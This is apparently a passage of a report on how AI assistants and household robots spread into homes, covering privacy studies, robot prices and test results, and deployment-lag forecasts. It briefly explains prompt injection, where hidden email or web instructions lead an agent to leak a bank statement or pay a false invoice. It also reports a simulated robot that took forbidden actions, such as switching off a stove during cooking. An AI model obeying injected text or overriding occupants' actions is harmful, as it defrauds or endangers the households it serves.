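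People can also come to share more with a speaker over time. Some participants in Ofcom's research had bought one to play music and later began using it for shopping lists and the family calendar, without ever deciding whether to share that information.

### People who did not choose the device

Bystanders may object more strongly than owners and have much less power to act on their objections. *These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron* (He, Lei and colleagues, 2026) is based on interviews of about 75 minutes each with 18 domestic workers in the UK, such as nannies and carers. All of them used smart devices with AI features both in their employers' homes and in their own.

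All 18 workers were concerned about cameras in their employers' homes. Features that interpret the footage made some of them more uneasy, because an employer could treat the results as a record of their work. One nanny described a camera turning towards her while she was holding a crying baby. If the system logs when the crying started, it also logs how long she took to respond. The same nanny discovered that a speaker still held data under a previous worker's name, and wondered what it would keep about her.

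Refusing was hard, especially for migrant workers who feared losing a job or a visa. Some said their placement agencies gave no advice on privacy, and one said her contract had not mentioned the cameras in the house. But a worker who complained about a camera in her bedroom got it moved to the living room, and several thought cameras could protect them by settling disputes about what had happened.

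Little of this would stop an employer from buying a camera, since the worker bears most of the loss of privacy and the employer gets most of the benefit. It may affect what the workers buy for themselves. Some had turned off facial recognition or cloud storage at home after seeing how their employers used them, and one avoided assistants that are always listening or kept them out of the bedroom. The study recruited only people who used such a device at home, so it could not include workers who had refused to have one at all.

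AI might help bystanders understand what a device is doing. *AI For Privacy in Smart Homes* (Albayaydh, Flechais and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 23 users, developers, designers and regulators, many of whom hoped that an assistant could explain privacy settings to people who don't control them. A cleaner could then ask a smart speaker whether it was keeping recordings, though she would still need the owner's agreement to change anything.

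### Two tests of public reaction

If privacy concern affects adoption, use should fall when people learn something alarming. On 31 May 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a case against Amazon over its assistant Alexa. The complaint alleged that Amazon kept children's voice recordings indefinitely unless a parent asked it to delete them, and that even then it did not delete all the transcripts. It also alleged that Amazon kept location data users had asked it to delete, and used the retained data to improve Alexa. More than 800,000 children had their own Alexa profiles, according to EPIC's *FTC Announces $25 Million Fine Against Amazon for Kids’ Privacy Violations* (2023).

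Amazon agreed to pay $25 million to settle, and the proposed order required it to tell users about the case and about the controls for deleting their data. On the same day, the FTC accused Amazon's camera company, Ring, of letting any employee or contractor see customers' private videos, and of having security so poor that hackers took over some cameras.

Amazon's published figures don't show whether families used Alexa less afterwards. Eurostat provides an indirect check, because it surveyed people before and after the case about why they didn't use connected devices. In 2022, according to EU Reporter, 41% said they had no need for them, 10% mentioned cost, and privacy came next. In 2024 the order was the same, and 41% again saw no need. Europeans' answers about all connected devices are a weak test of the effect of an American case about children's recordings, but they show no sign of a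 lasting shift.

Amazon's removal of a privacy setting in March 2025 looks like a cleaner test. The setting had let some Echo owners stop their speakers from sending voice recordings to Amazon's servers. BGR's *You Can No Longer Stop Alexa From Sending Voice Recordings To Amazon* reports that the company explained the change by saying generative AI relied on the processing power of its cloud. An expert at Washington University in St. Louis said Amazon also wanted the commands to train Alexa+. Customers could still tell Amazon not to save their recordings, but would lose voice ID, which lets Alexa recognise who is speaking.

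Amazon said less than 0.03% of customers had used the old setting, according to SecurityWeek. Even if all of them had thrown out their speakers, the drop would have been too small to show up in a survey. But that share understates demand for such a setting, because it worked on only three devices, in the United States and in English. If 5% of customers had one of those devices, up to 0.6% of the people who could have used the setting did so. Others may not have known it existed.

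Tens of millions of people have since joined Alexa+, so the change did not stop it from spreading. Nobody knows how many more would have joined if it had kept their recordings at home. A lasting boycott would probably be visible by now, but the growth from giving Alexa+ to Prime members for free could easily hide a loss of a few percent.

### Agents that can read email and spend money

The evidence on speakers may not carry over to agents, because agents can expose a household to much greater harm. A stranger who obtains a week of speaker recordings may learn a family's taste in music and hear some arguments, but one who controls an agent with access to email can often use password-reset messages to get into the family's other accounts.

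An attacker can misuse an AI agent without a password by hiding instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads. If the agent treats these instructions as its user's, it might forward a bank statement or pay a false invoice. Security researchers call this prompt injection. It is most dangerous when the same agent can see private information, reads material from outsiders and can send messages or money.

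Removing any one of those abilities limits the damage but also removes something the household wanted. If an agent can only draft emails, it can't send the family's secrets to anyone, but it also can't confirm an appointment with the plumber. Giving the agent a separate payment card with a low limit reduces its usefulness less. The household can also approve every payment, but people tend to do this carelessly.

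So far, many of Muse's users have been willing to take the risk, and this may be reasonable. If an agent has a one in a thousand chance each year of losing the family $5,000, the expected loss is $5 a year, far less than a gain of $450. But nobody yet has a long record from which to estimate that chance. Losses could also hit many homes in the same week, because millions of agents run on the same few companies' models and could share a flaw. That might slow adoption more than years of unease about microphones.

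### Keeping the data at home

Processing requests on a device in the home might ease privacy concerns, because recordings would never reach the company. *Privacy across the boundary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much this would reassure people. The researchers surveyed 412 adults in China, most with a university degree, and interviewed 40 of them. Participants rated the privacy risk of a home assistant from 1 to 7 according to how far their data travelled and who received it.

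| Where the data goes | Average perceived risk |
|---|---|
| Stays on the device | 4.59 |
| Travels within the home | 4.55 |
| Travels over the internet | 4.89 |
| Goes to the assistant's provider only | 4.66 |
| Goes to other companies | 4.85 |

Risk ratings rose when data left the home or reached other companies, but the increases, though statistically significant, were small, at about a third of a point or less. Ratings differed more by the kind of data, at 4.30 for daily tasks, 4.89 for communications and 5.28 for payment details in online shopping. People sounded more alarmed in the interviews, where one compared passing data to other companies to "hiring a bodyguard who then invites strangers into your house". The ratings don't measure decisions to buy, but they suggest that local processing would remove only a small part of the worry.

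Distrust may be part of the reason. Participants in Zhang and colleagues' study doubted that companies would keep promises to anonymise data before sharing it, so the promises did little to reassure them. Local processing also requires trust, because a family can see that a speaker is unplugged but not where it processes their requests.

Local processing also makes the assistant less capable, because a device at home has far less computing power than a data centre. At the success rates from the tests in simulated homes, a household that makes 20 simple requests a day would see about 43 failures a week with the smallest model, which could run on a good home computer, compared with 8 with the best large one. Few people who are only mildly worried about privacy would accept that many more failures. Small models are improving, but households will compare them with the large models available at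 the time.

A mixed system such as Home Assistant's gives up less privacy if it sends only the harder requests to a company's model, because fewer requests leave the house. Those requests may be the more personal ones, though, since fixed commands don't cover questions about things like a rash.

Local processing can protect even less when an agent runs errands. Wherever the model runs, the grocer needs the order and the address, and the bank sees the payment. A family with its own model would benefit from not giving an AI company access to its whole mailbox. But an email with hidden instructions would still reach the agent, and a smaller model might be easier to fool.

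## Household robots: the case where every constraint applies at once

Even if a household robot processes everything locally, it carries cameras from room to room, so it can see more of a family's life than a speaker on a shelf can hear. It also faces obstacles that assistants on phones and speakers mostly avoid. A company has to build and ship each robot. The household has to afford the robot and have space for its charger, and the robot has to fit through the doors and reach the shelves. Someone has to repair it when a finger breaks. It also has to be safe around a toddler, even if it is strong enough to carry a full laundry basket.

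Robots with arms have no installed base like the one that received Alexa+, so even with better software, they still have to be manufactured. 1X, which makes the NEO robot, says in *NEO Factory* (2026) that it is working towards building 10,000 a year and expects to reach a rate of 100,000 a year by the end of 2027. At that rate, 1X would need 130 years to supply one in ten American homes, or about 13 million. To do it in five years, 1X and its competitors would have to build 2.6 million robots a year for the United States alone.

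### What households could buy by December 2026

The next table compares six robots that companies have built or advertised for housework. The NEO prices come from Merritt's *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* (2025), and the details of Weave's two robots come from New Atlas' *$8,000 robot is ready to take over all laundry and bed-making duties*. Figure 03's price comes from *Where Autonomy Works*, Epoch AI's review of robot abilities by Rivière and Denain (2026), and the claim about human help comes from The Decoder's *Figure AI claims its Figure 03 robot can wash dishes, clean floors*. IIoT World covers Tesla's Optimus, and AFP's *AI robot cleaners leave the lab for China's living rooms* (2026) describes the robot from X Square, a Chinese company.

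| Robot | Price | Stage reached | Human help | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEO (1X) | $20,000, or $499 a month | Orders; first units for employees' homes | Remote operator for chores it does not know | Merritt; 1X |
| Isaac 0 (Weave) | about $8,000 | Delivered to some homes and businesses in California | Remote staff may finish the job | New Atlas |
| Isaac 1 (Weave) | $8,000, or $449 a month | Deposits | Remote staff may finish the job | New Atlas |
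| Figure 03 | $130,000 | Filmed demonstrations | None in the launch film, according to Figure | Rivière and Denain; The Decoder |
| Optimus (Tesla) | Target under $20,000 | Early units for training inside Tesla | – | IIoT World |
| Quanta X1 Pro (X Square) | 149 yuan ($22) for a three-hour visit | Paid visits to homes | An engineer and a cleaner come too | AFP |

1X has by far the longest list of customers. It took orders for 10,000 NEOs in five days in October 2025, but by the following April it was still giving priority to its employees, who test the robots at home. Buyers who pay the full $20,000 get their robots before subscribers do, according to Robotics 24/7's *1X announces NEO consumer-ready humanoid robot pre-order details, with $200 deposit*. Apparently no customer had received a NEO when Koetsier wrote about it in early November 2026.

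Owners can require a remote operator to get their permission before guiding NEO, blur people in the operator's view and mark rooms as off limits. Particle News also reports that in independent demonstrations, NEO showed limited autonomy, worked slowly and had trouble with balance. 1X plans to fix these problems with software updates based on what it learns from remotely guided sessions. The hardware seems further along, with hands that can sense touch and control their grip. But Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, argues that NEO still needs reliable autonomy before it can do everyday chores.

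Weave's page at the start-up investor Y Combinator said a robot that folded laundry and tidied would ship in the autumn of 2025. In February 2026 the company instead began shipping Isaac 0, which stays in front of a table and folds clothes. *Weave’s $8K Laundry Robot Still Needs Human Help* (Jungco, 2026) reports that a load takes it 30 to 90 minutes. The wheeled Isaac 1 can also make beds and clear clutter. Weave was taking $250 deposits for it in the summer and hoped to start shipping in the autumn.

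There can't be many Isaac 0s at work. Weave says that together they fold more than 1,000 pounds of laundry a week. At 10 pounds a load, that is about 100 loads, or the laundry of 25 families that each do four loads a week. Some of the robots are in businesses, which probably fold far more than a family does, so the number in homes could be even smaller.

Sources disagree on Figure's price. The investment research company Sacra reports that Figure charges about $1,000 a month per robot, including maintenance. At that rate it would take almost 11 years to collect $130,000, so either the robot costs much less than that to make or Figure is accepting a loss to get robots into use. Tesla began making production-quality Optimus robots in the autumn, according to *Media Monitor* (2026). Electrek reported that in January Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had admitted that none was doing useful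 work in the company's own factories. He now hopes the robots will do useful work outside Tesla in 2027 (TechRepublic's *Tesla Optimus Robot Launch Timeline Targets 2027 Scale* (2026)).

Anyone with $29,900 can already order the H2, a humanoid robot from the Chinese company Unitree, but it doesn't do household chores such as washing dishes. In a promotional video, a newer version fights off an intruder and lifts a car off a trapped person. *Media Monitor* notes that the video doesn't show whether someone was controlling the robot.

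Shipments of humanoid robots are growing fast, but mostly outside the home. HumanoidMegaHub cites a Counterpoint Research estimate that companies shipped more than 16,000 in the third quarter of 2026, with theme parks, shops and public venues behind most of the growth. A shipped robot may also do no work. In Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026), the founder of the robotics company LinkerBot estimates that customers installed about 20,000 humanoids in 2025, but that only a few thousand were working. Buyers had wanted most of the others for entertainment.

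### Hiring a robot for three hours

X Square has sent robots into more ordinary homes than most of its competitors by selling robot visits instead of the robots themselves. It makes ambitious claims for its WALL-B robot, whose chores include cleaning cat litter boxes, watering plants and walking pets, according to Newsgd's *Guangdong-developed robotic housekeeper rolls out*.

When a reporter booked a visit from X Square's cleaning robot in May, it took about six minutes to arrange four books and seemed unsure what to do when something unexpected happened, according to Hu (2026) in *China’s X Square Launches Home Cleaning Robot Service in Beijing, Shenzhen*. The robot could not sweep or mop, and a poor network connection could make its movements shaky. A human supervisor came with it. On the visit AFP describes, a cleaner scrubbed the floor while the robot picked up rubbish and spent several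 minutes folding a pair of trousers. The cleaner said the robot had reduced the workload a bit.

The supervisor told Hu that the service had received more than 400 orders, mostly from people interested in robots, such as families who wanted their children to see one at work. AFP counted around 200 households. These are first trials, so they are weak evidence of how many families would book a robot every week.

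The price is also a poor guide to what the service costs to provide. At launch, three hours cost 74 yuan, about half the price of an ordinary clean, according to the Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *China's first domestic cleaning robot enters service in Shenzhen*. By May, the price was about the same as for a cleaner alone. X Square can hardly profit from sending an engineer along at that price, but it collects data from homes new to its robots, which it can use to train them.

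A free trial in Wuhan could show what keeps households from using robots when price isn't an obstacle. Another Chinese company planned to place 100 humanoids in ordinary homes there starting in the third quarter of 2026, according to China Daily's *Robot housekeepers set to enter homes in trial* (2026). The most useful result would be how many of the families still used the robot after a few months.

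### Working in an unfamiliar home

A robot that folds towels perfectly in its maker's laboratory may fail in a kitchen with different drawers, so researchers test whether its skills transfer to homes not in its training data. The strongest evidence comes from Physical Intelligence, which develops AI models for robots.

For *π0.5* (2025), the company's researchers took robots into three real homes that were not in the model's training data and told them to clean up a kitchen and a bedroom. The robots put items in drawers, clothes in a laundry basket and dishes in the sink, and succeeded consistently in all three. Rivière and Denain report that the training data came from about 104 homes, and that the model did nearly as well as one trained directly on the test rooms. But the robot often needed more than one try, and three homes are too few to show how well it would work in a really awkward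 one.

A later version, π0.6, folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home. Physical Intelligence reports that its robots succeed with 95% of T-shirts and shorts but only 75% of harder items such as jeans. In a load of 20 T-shirts and four pairs of jeans, that would leave about one T-shirt and one pair of jeans to refold. Refolding them is a small nuisance compared with a dropped wine glass, which is one reason laundry is a sensible first job for a robot.

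Rivière and Denain reviewed six household tasks in February 2026. The table shows how close each was to everyday use. "Validated in lab" means robots could do most of the task fairly reliably under controlled conditions.

| Task | Stage | What was still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Fold basic laundry | Validated in lab | Commercial use with a full range of clothes |
| Tidy a bedroom | Validated in lab | Reliable success on the first try |
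| Clean a kitchen | Significant limits in lab | One robot that can load dishes, put things away and wipe surfaces |
| Take out the rubbish | Significant limits in lab | Removing the bag from an indoor bin and closing it |
| Water plants | Significant limits in lab | Keeping water off the leaves and floor |
| Cook simple meals | Early research stage | A complete pasta dish or salad |

Robots do much better when the items are all alike. A robot from DYNA Robotics folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with a 99.4% success rate and no human help, and the company's robots have folded over 200,000 towels for commercial clients. But a 99.4% success rate might not be good enough for dishes. At that rate, a robot that handled 30 plates and glasses a day would make a mistake every five or six days, though not every mistake would break something.

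For a household, the time between human interventions matters as much as the success rate, because it determines whether the family can go out while the robot works. Companies tend to report this time in relative terms. Physical Intelligence (2026) describes Weave's robots folding customers' clothes in a San Francisco laundromat. Adding Weave's own data to the model's early training halved the number of interventions per load and cut repeated failures to grasp an item by 42%. Another company's robot, which packed orders in a warehouse for a full shift, worked without help 96.4% of the time. At that rate, a home robot working for four hours would need almost nine minutes of help in total. A remote operator could easily provide that, but it would be annoying for someone who had to come home from work to do it.

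*HomeLoop* (2026) reports less encouraging results from simulated homes. An AI model called Gemma directed a robot and the home's connected devices through everyday tasks. The researchers developed the tasks in one main house and tried them in ten others. They kept only the 174 combinations of home and task that a simple scripted program could complete, so every one was possible. Gemma passed 42.0% of them. If it had done as well as it did on the same tasks in the main house, it would have passed 60.3%.

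Some of the failures would worry a family more than an untidy shelf would. Gemma did something forbidden in 15 of the new trials, but never in the main house. In seven of the eight homes where the task applied, it switched off the stove while someone was cooking. A manufacturer that tested only in the main house would not have found these violations.

*HomeLoop* tested Gemma once on each qualifying combination, and a stronger model might do better. The test was also favourable because it excluded about a third of all combinations. In those, the home lacked something the task needed or the robot could not reach or carry it, and a better AI model would not extend the robot's physical reach.

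### The record of simpler robots

Robot vacuum cleaners are the only household robots that have spread widely, and they have been on sale for a long time; the first Roomba came out in 2002. Rivière and Denain call cleaning and lawn-mowing robots ubiquitous and put their combined market at $10 billion. If that is a year's sales and the average machine costs $400, people buy about 25 million a year, or roughly one for every 100 homes in the world. Some of those are mowers and many replace older machines, so the share of homes with a robot vacuum must be growing by less than one percentage point a year.

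These machines avoid most of what makes NEO difficult. Rivière and Denain point out that a robot crossing a room can be 10 centimetres off course without doing any harm, but a hand reaching for a glass can't. Robot vacuums are also too small to hurt anyone much, and a household that dislikes one can put it in a cupboard and go back to its old vacuum cleaner. People still have to clear the floor for them. Their success shows that households will buy a cheap robot that does a single chore imperfectly, but not that they would pay 50 times as much for one that does several chores imperfectly.

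Robots with no clear job have done worse. De Graaf, Ben Allouch and van Dijk placed 70 Karotz robots, which are small, internet-connected talking rabbits, in people's homes for six months and asked those who refused or stopped using them why (*Why Do They Refuse to Use My Robot?*, 2017). They concluded that a robot has to be enjoyable and easy to use to attract people at first, but useful to keep them. Karotz had no arms, so the study doesn't show how families would treat a robot that folds their clothes. Still, the curiosity that brings X Square its bookings will probably wear off too, and people will then keep a $20,000 robot only if it saves them enough time.

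### What an hour of saved housework costs

The cost of each hour that a robot saves is

cost per hour = (price ÷ years of use + yearly service) ÷ (52 × hours saved a week)

A NEO costs $20,000. Suppose it lasts five years and needs $1,000 of service and repairs a year. If it does six hours of housework a week that someone would otherwise have done, but needs an hour of clearing up, supervision and upkeep, it saves five hours a week at $19 an hour, which is less than a cleaner who charges $30 an hour. Every input except the NEO's price is an assumption, and the table shows what happens when one or two of them change.

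| Assumption | Cost per year | Hours saved a week | Cost per hour saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $5,000 | 5 | $19 |
| Service costs $2,000 a year | $6,000 | 5 | $23 |
| Robot lasts three years | $7,667 | 5 | $29 |
| Robot costs $10,000 | $3,000 | 5 | $12 |
| Robot saves two hours a week | $5,000 | 2 | $48 |
| Robot costs $10,000 and saves two hours | $3,000 | 2 | $29 |

The number of hours the robot saves matters most. At $20,000, it has to save about three hours and 10 minutes a week to match the cost of a cleaner at $30 an hour. A robot that saves five hours a week is cheaper than the cleaner even if it lasts only three years, but one that saves two hours is barely cheaper even at half the price.

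Today's robots probably don't save that much. If a person folds a load of laundry in 15 minutes, a family with four loads a week can save at most an hour by having a robot fold them. With the same assumptions about service and lifespan, an $8,000 robot that only folds would cost $50 for each hour saved. To save five hours, a robot also has to clean the kitchen, and the evidence on kitchen cleaning is weaker.

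The comparison also depends on what the household does now. A family that does its own housework and values its time at $15 an hour, as in the earlier example, would turn down even a robot that saves five hours a week. In Beijing, an hour of cleaning costs a little over $7, since Hu paid 148 yuan for three hours and found that a regular cleaner cost about the same. A $20,000 robot would have to save more than 13 hours a week there to justify its price.

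A robot's slowness matters less if it can work unattended. Rivière and Denain found that robots take two to ten times as long as people on household tasks. If NEO took five times as long as a person, six hours of housework would take it 30 hours, or seven to eight of its four-hour battery charges. At about one charge a day, it would finish in about a week. But if the robot needed someone nearby, as early washing machines did, a person would have to stay with it for 30 hours to avoid six hours of housework.

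Subscribing reduces the risk. At $499 a month, a household would take 40 months to spend $20,000, and it can cancel after six months, having spent about $3,000. That is still a lot to spend to learn that the robot saves only two hours a week, but it is much better than owning a robot that nobody uses.

### Why robots might spread faster, or slower

Optimists expect the price to fall while the robots learn to do more, and both have begun to happen. Isaac 1 costs the same as Isaac 0 did a few months earlier, but it can move around the house and does more chores. If 1X does reach production of 100,000 robots a year, it should be able to make each one more cheaply.

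Robots could also learn faster than a single family could teach them. An update can pass a skill learned in one home to every other robot, and perhaps to robots of a different design. In April 2026 Physical Intelligence's π0.7 model folded T-shirts with a type of robot arm for which the company had no laundry-folding data, ForkLog reported. In October the company opened its latest models to other companies, which can adapt them to their own robots, so a new manufacturer may not have to train a robot for household tasks from scratch. Figure has arranged to collect video of people moving around in 100,000 homes.

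The best reason to think that robots will not repeat the slow spread of the washing machine is that they can improve after delivery, which washing machines never did. The results from 104 training homes suggest that robots struggle with the variety between homes partly because they have too little training data, which companies can fix. *HomeLoop* doesn't really contradict this, because it tested how well a general model planned its actions, not how well a robot trained on many homes could move.

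Sceptics have a stronger case on safety and repair, where more data helps less. NEO weighs 66 pounds and has a soft body, but 1X says it can lift about 154 pounds. Robots in Chinese homes currently work beside a person who can press an emergency stop, and Yang Jianfei of Nanyang Technological University told AFP that there were no recognised industry-wide safety standards. Regulators can't write good standards without experience of robots in homes, and cautious parents may not want a robot in theirs. One widely reported injury to a child could set back every manufacturer.

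Repair has had much less attention. 1X itself makes nearly every part of its NEO robot, including the motors, the batteries and the tendons that move the limbs. This may lower the price and help the company improve the design quickly, but a local repairer would presumably have to get parts from 1X. While the robot is away for repair, the family has to do the housework and may still be paying the subscription.

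Remote help is another cost that could persist. According to Sacra's *Hidden Labor Costs at Weave Robotics*, Weave's specialists usually step in for five to ten seconds at a time. If a load needed ten interventions of ten seconds and the specialist earned $20 an hour, the help would cost about 56 cents. Weave could easily afford that from a $449 subscription, even allowing for the time specialists spend waiting. But if an operator had to guide NEO through five hours of chores a week at the same wage, the help would cost $5,200 a year, out of $5,988 in subscription revenue. 1X can offer that much help to a few thousand early customers while its robots learn, but not to millions.

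A household that rented a robot for a few hours would not have to store it, repair it or spend $20,000 on it. In China, customers of the robot maker AGIBOT's rental platform can already hire a humanoid from $517 a day, according to PYMNTS's *Weave’s $8,000 Robot Finally Folds Your Laundry*. That price includes an operator and is far too high for housework. If a robot cost its owner $5,000 a year and visited 15 homes a week for three hours each, the owner could cover that cost by charging a little over $2 an hour, before transport. An operator costs many times that, so visiting robots will stay about as expensive as cleaners until companies are willing to send them without one.

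## What the constraints do to forecasts of AI timelines

A company that could send out cleaning robots without operators would still have to persuade households to book them. Forecasts of AI often skip this stage or combine it with earlier ones. The capability date for a household task is when an AI system can first do it under test conditions. A company starts selling a product that does the task some time after that, and half of homes are using it only later. The deployment lag is the time from the capability date to use by a stated share of households.

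Laundry robots show that a technology can work in the laboratory and be sold as a product long before it is common in homes. Robots could already fold basic laundry in laboratories by early 2026, when Weave delivered its first ones, but the share of all homes with such a robot still rounds to zero. A prediction of "laundry robots by 2026" would have been right about the laboratory and the product but badly wrong about homes.

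Evidence about when a capable AI model will arrive is a poor guide to when a useful product will follow, or when households will use it. In his lecture slides *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan describes a "big gap between models and products" and warns that evaluating a model doesn't show whether a product is useful. People may also buy a useful product and not use it, which only household surveys can measure.

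### Adding up the years

Suppose an AI system first manages some household task in tests in 2027, and a company needs one year to turn it into a product. The product would then reach half of homes in 2040 if adoption takes 12 years, or in 2031 if it takes three.

| Capability date | Half of homes, if use takes 3 years to spread | Half of homes, if it takes 12 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 2031 | 2040 |
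| 2029 | 2033 | 2042 |

A two-year delay in the capability pushes back the forecast date for household adoption by two years, whereas taking a slow delivery route rather than a quick one pushes it back by nine. For homes, whether AI will manage a chore in 2027 or 2029 is therefore a smaller uncertainty than how it will be delivered.

Both speeds have some basis. Epoch AI gets twelve years by extrapolating the historical trend to a product launched in 2022. Three years is close to the pace of chatbots, which half of American adults were using every week about three years and three months after ChatGPT's launch. If the capability is dated to GPT-3 in 2020, the whole deployment lag was a little under six years, including more than two years before there was a popular product.

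Twelve years is not a pessimistic figure for robots. Half of American homes is about 65 million. If all manufacturers together built 100,000 robots for American homes in 2028 and doubled their output every year, their combined total would pass 65 million in 2037, when they would be building about 50 million a year. This calculation ignores robots that wear out, and few makers of large machines have doubled production ten years in a row.

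The sum oversimplifies by treating every capability as if it had to spread into homes separately. A household may take years to get its first trusted assistant. But once half of homes use an agent for groceries, an update can give them all a new skill, such as disputing a medical bill, and the lag for that skill might be a few months.

### The argument for decades

The case for a long lag consists of four claims: a test result is not a product, every home has to make its own effort to adopt the technology, earlier home technologies took a decade or more to spread, and AI will follow the same pattern.

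Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor argue that there is a gap between AI's performance in tests and in products in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world gradually. Steve Newman goes through their reasoning and quotes several of their examples in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but the exam mostly tests knowledge that a language model can retrieve, so the score is little evidence of whether it could practise law. A tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in its developer's tests, then missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it. The simulated robot that switched off the stove in unfamiliar homes, but never in the one where researchers had developed the tasks, is a domestic example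 of this gap.

This claim is well supported, but it doesn't show how long the gap will last. A company may close the gap in a year, as the calculation assumes, or may need ten years to achieve the last few percent of reliability.

The claim about repeated effort draws on industrial history. In *Big tech transitions are slow* (Roots of Progress, 2024), Jason Crawford observes that electric motors appeared in the late 1800s but transformed factories only about 50 years later. Factory owners gained little by replacing a steam engine with one large motor. The benefit came from giving each machine its own motor and then rearranging the machines to suit the flow of work, which each factory had to do for itself. Homes are smaller than factories, but there are far more of them, and a family has no engineer to plan the change.

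Crawford also describes how new machines can increase the work they seem likely to eliminate. Railways could carry goods between towns but not to farms, so American farmers and carriers needed more horses, and the agricultural census of 1860 recorded how fast the number of horses was growing. Similarly, an agent that makes ordering effortless might leave a family with more parcels to open and send back.

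Some of the delay in Crawford's examples, though, came before the technology could do the job. Thomas Newcomen built a practical steam engine in 1712, and two centuries later farmers were still ploughing with horses. But Newcomen's engine could only move back and forth, which suited pumps but not mills, and steam engines never became light enough for most fields, so farmers had to wait for the internal combustion engine. Counting from 1712 makes the deployment lag look much longer than it was.

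The evidence that home technologies take a decade or more to spread is stronger for bulky appliances than for small devices. Dishwashers have long worked well, but *The future(s) of unpaid work* (Lehdonvirta, Shi and colleagues, 2023) reports that only 41% of British households had one in 2011 and 25% of Japanese households in 2014. It suggests that small homes and the low cost of women's labour may explain Japan's figure. Smartphones, by contrast, reached half of Americans about five years after the iPhone's launch.

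The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company that created the Roomba, gives longer estimates in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*. He estimates that a research idea takes 10 to 20 years to become a solid laboratory demonstration. Bringing a finished product to a mass market is a separate stage, which he estimates typically takes 20 years or more for software and longer for hardware. He thinks reshaping an economy takes over 50 years of deployment at scale. A period of hype comes between research and deployment, and he thinks people make bad predictions by jumping from one of these time scales to another.

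One of Brooks's examples is Linux, an operating system from 1991. Every computer science graduate student had heard of it within five years, but Microsoft did not adopt it until 2012. His other example is the self-driving car. He first heard a talk about one driving on a motorway near Munich in 1987, and first rode in a forerunner of Waymo's cars in 2012. Waymo now has a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, still a tiny share of the city's cars.

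Both examples depend on the choice of dates. By 2012 hundreds of millions of people were carrying phones that ran Android, which is built on Linux, and most of them had never decided to adopt Linux. A rival company's acceptance is therefore an odd way to date its spread. The Munich car of 1987 could not have taken a passenger across a city, so much of the time since then was spent developing the capability. Brooks is more convincing on how hard it is to scale up anything with a physical part. He notes that a Waymo recently dropped him somewhere other than his house, despite more than 20 minutes on the line with customer support.

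In a later guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI won't escape this pattern because many of the limits on it lie outside the AI system, so improving the system cannot remove them. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although better technology exists and the drawbacks of the delay are obvious. At home, a device maker, a landlord or a shop may refuse an assistant permission, however capable it is.

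A long lag follows only if all four claims hold for a particular product. They hold fairly well for a humanoid robot. For an agent on a phone, the second and third are doubtful, and the fourth depends on how many outside companies need to cooperate.

### Reasons to expect a shorter lag

Software can spread within weeks to devices that people already own, faster than refrigerators ever spread into homes. Epoch AI notes that half of eligible iPhones switched to a new version of iOS in about five weeks, and 70% in about five months.

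Narayanan and Kapoor reply that "deployment is not diffusion", meaning that people can have access to a technology without using it regularly. Their best evidence is the low use of "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering. Almost a year after these became available in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that instant delivery has removed one delay, but think it has made the overall process only slightly faster.

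Later events weaken their point. When OpenAI released GPT-5, ChatGPT began choosing between models automatically, and use of the thinking models rose dramatically. Users didn't need years to change their habits once they no longer had to choose a model from a menu. A company can fix a confusing product for everyone in one day, much as Amazon updated televisions without asking. But changing a menu won't help if a parent is reluctant to give an agent the family's bank details.

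AI might also take over much of the set-up and support that earlier technologies left to the household. Newman suggests that AI may be unusually flexible and adapt to the job, whereas people had to reorganise jobs around earlier machines. Factories needed a new layout for the electric motor, but a plumber doesn't have to change anything to take a phone call from an AI agent. Robot makers have a similar reason for building humanoids, since a robot shaped like a person can in principle use existing stairs and cupboards. This seems the most promising of the replies for tasks done by phone or on ordinary websites. It is weaker for tasks in which another company has to grant access.

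Narayanan and Kapoor dispute the third reply, that chatbots have already broken the historical pattern. They object to a popular chart in which ChatGPT reaches 100 million users in about two months, much faster than Instagram, Spotify or Netflix. Those services faced obstacles to early growth: social networks are of little use until friends join, Spotify was at first open only by invitation, and Netflix charged a subscription. Two months is also too short to show more than how many curious people will try a free product. They point out that a year later ChatGPT had apparently only doubled its users, to 200 million.

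These are fair criticisms of the chart, but the last one is now out of date. Almost two-thirds of American adults were using AI every week by May 2026, so it is no longer plausible that most users are early enthusiasts.

A better objection is that people use chatbots lightly. Second Thoughts cites a study in which 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, within two years of the first mass-market product, compared with 20% for personal computers after three years. But generative AI accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. A PC also cost much more, so buying one showed greater commitment than opening a free chatbot. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that, depending on the measure, generative AI may have spread more slowly than the PC. Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, also thinks the adoption of generative AI is entirely ordinary (*GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*,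 How to Think About Technology, 2026).

Chatbots have clearly broken the pattern for regular use but not yet for reliance, and a household assistant that saves several hours a week would need something closer to reliance. So three years is a reasonable guess for how soon half of homes might use a phone agent now and then, but it may be too short for families to let one handle their bills.

### Laboratories don't have to wait for homes

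A long delay in deploying AI assistants to homes would not necessarily slow AI research, because AI companies can use their own models as soon as they finish training them. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the *AI 2027* scenario, bases its current forecasts on this internal use.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself causes about 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their model's most aggressive forecast gave a probability of under 4% to a speed-up that large by November.

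All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow AI development. By this they mean, roughly, that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

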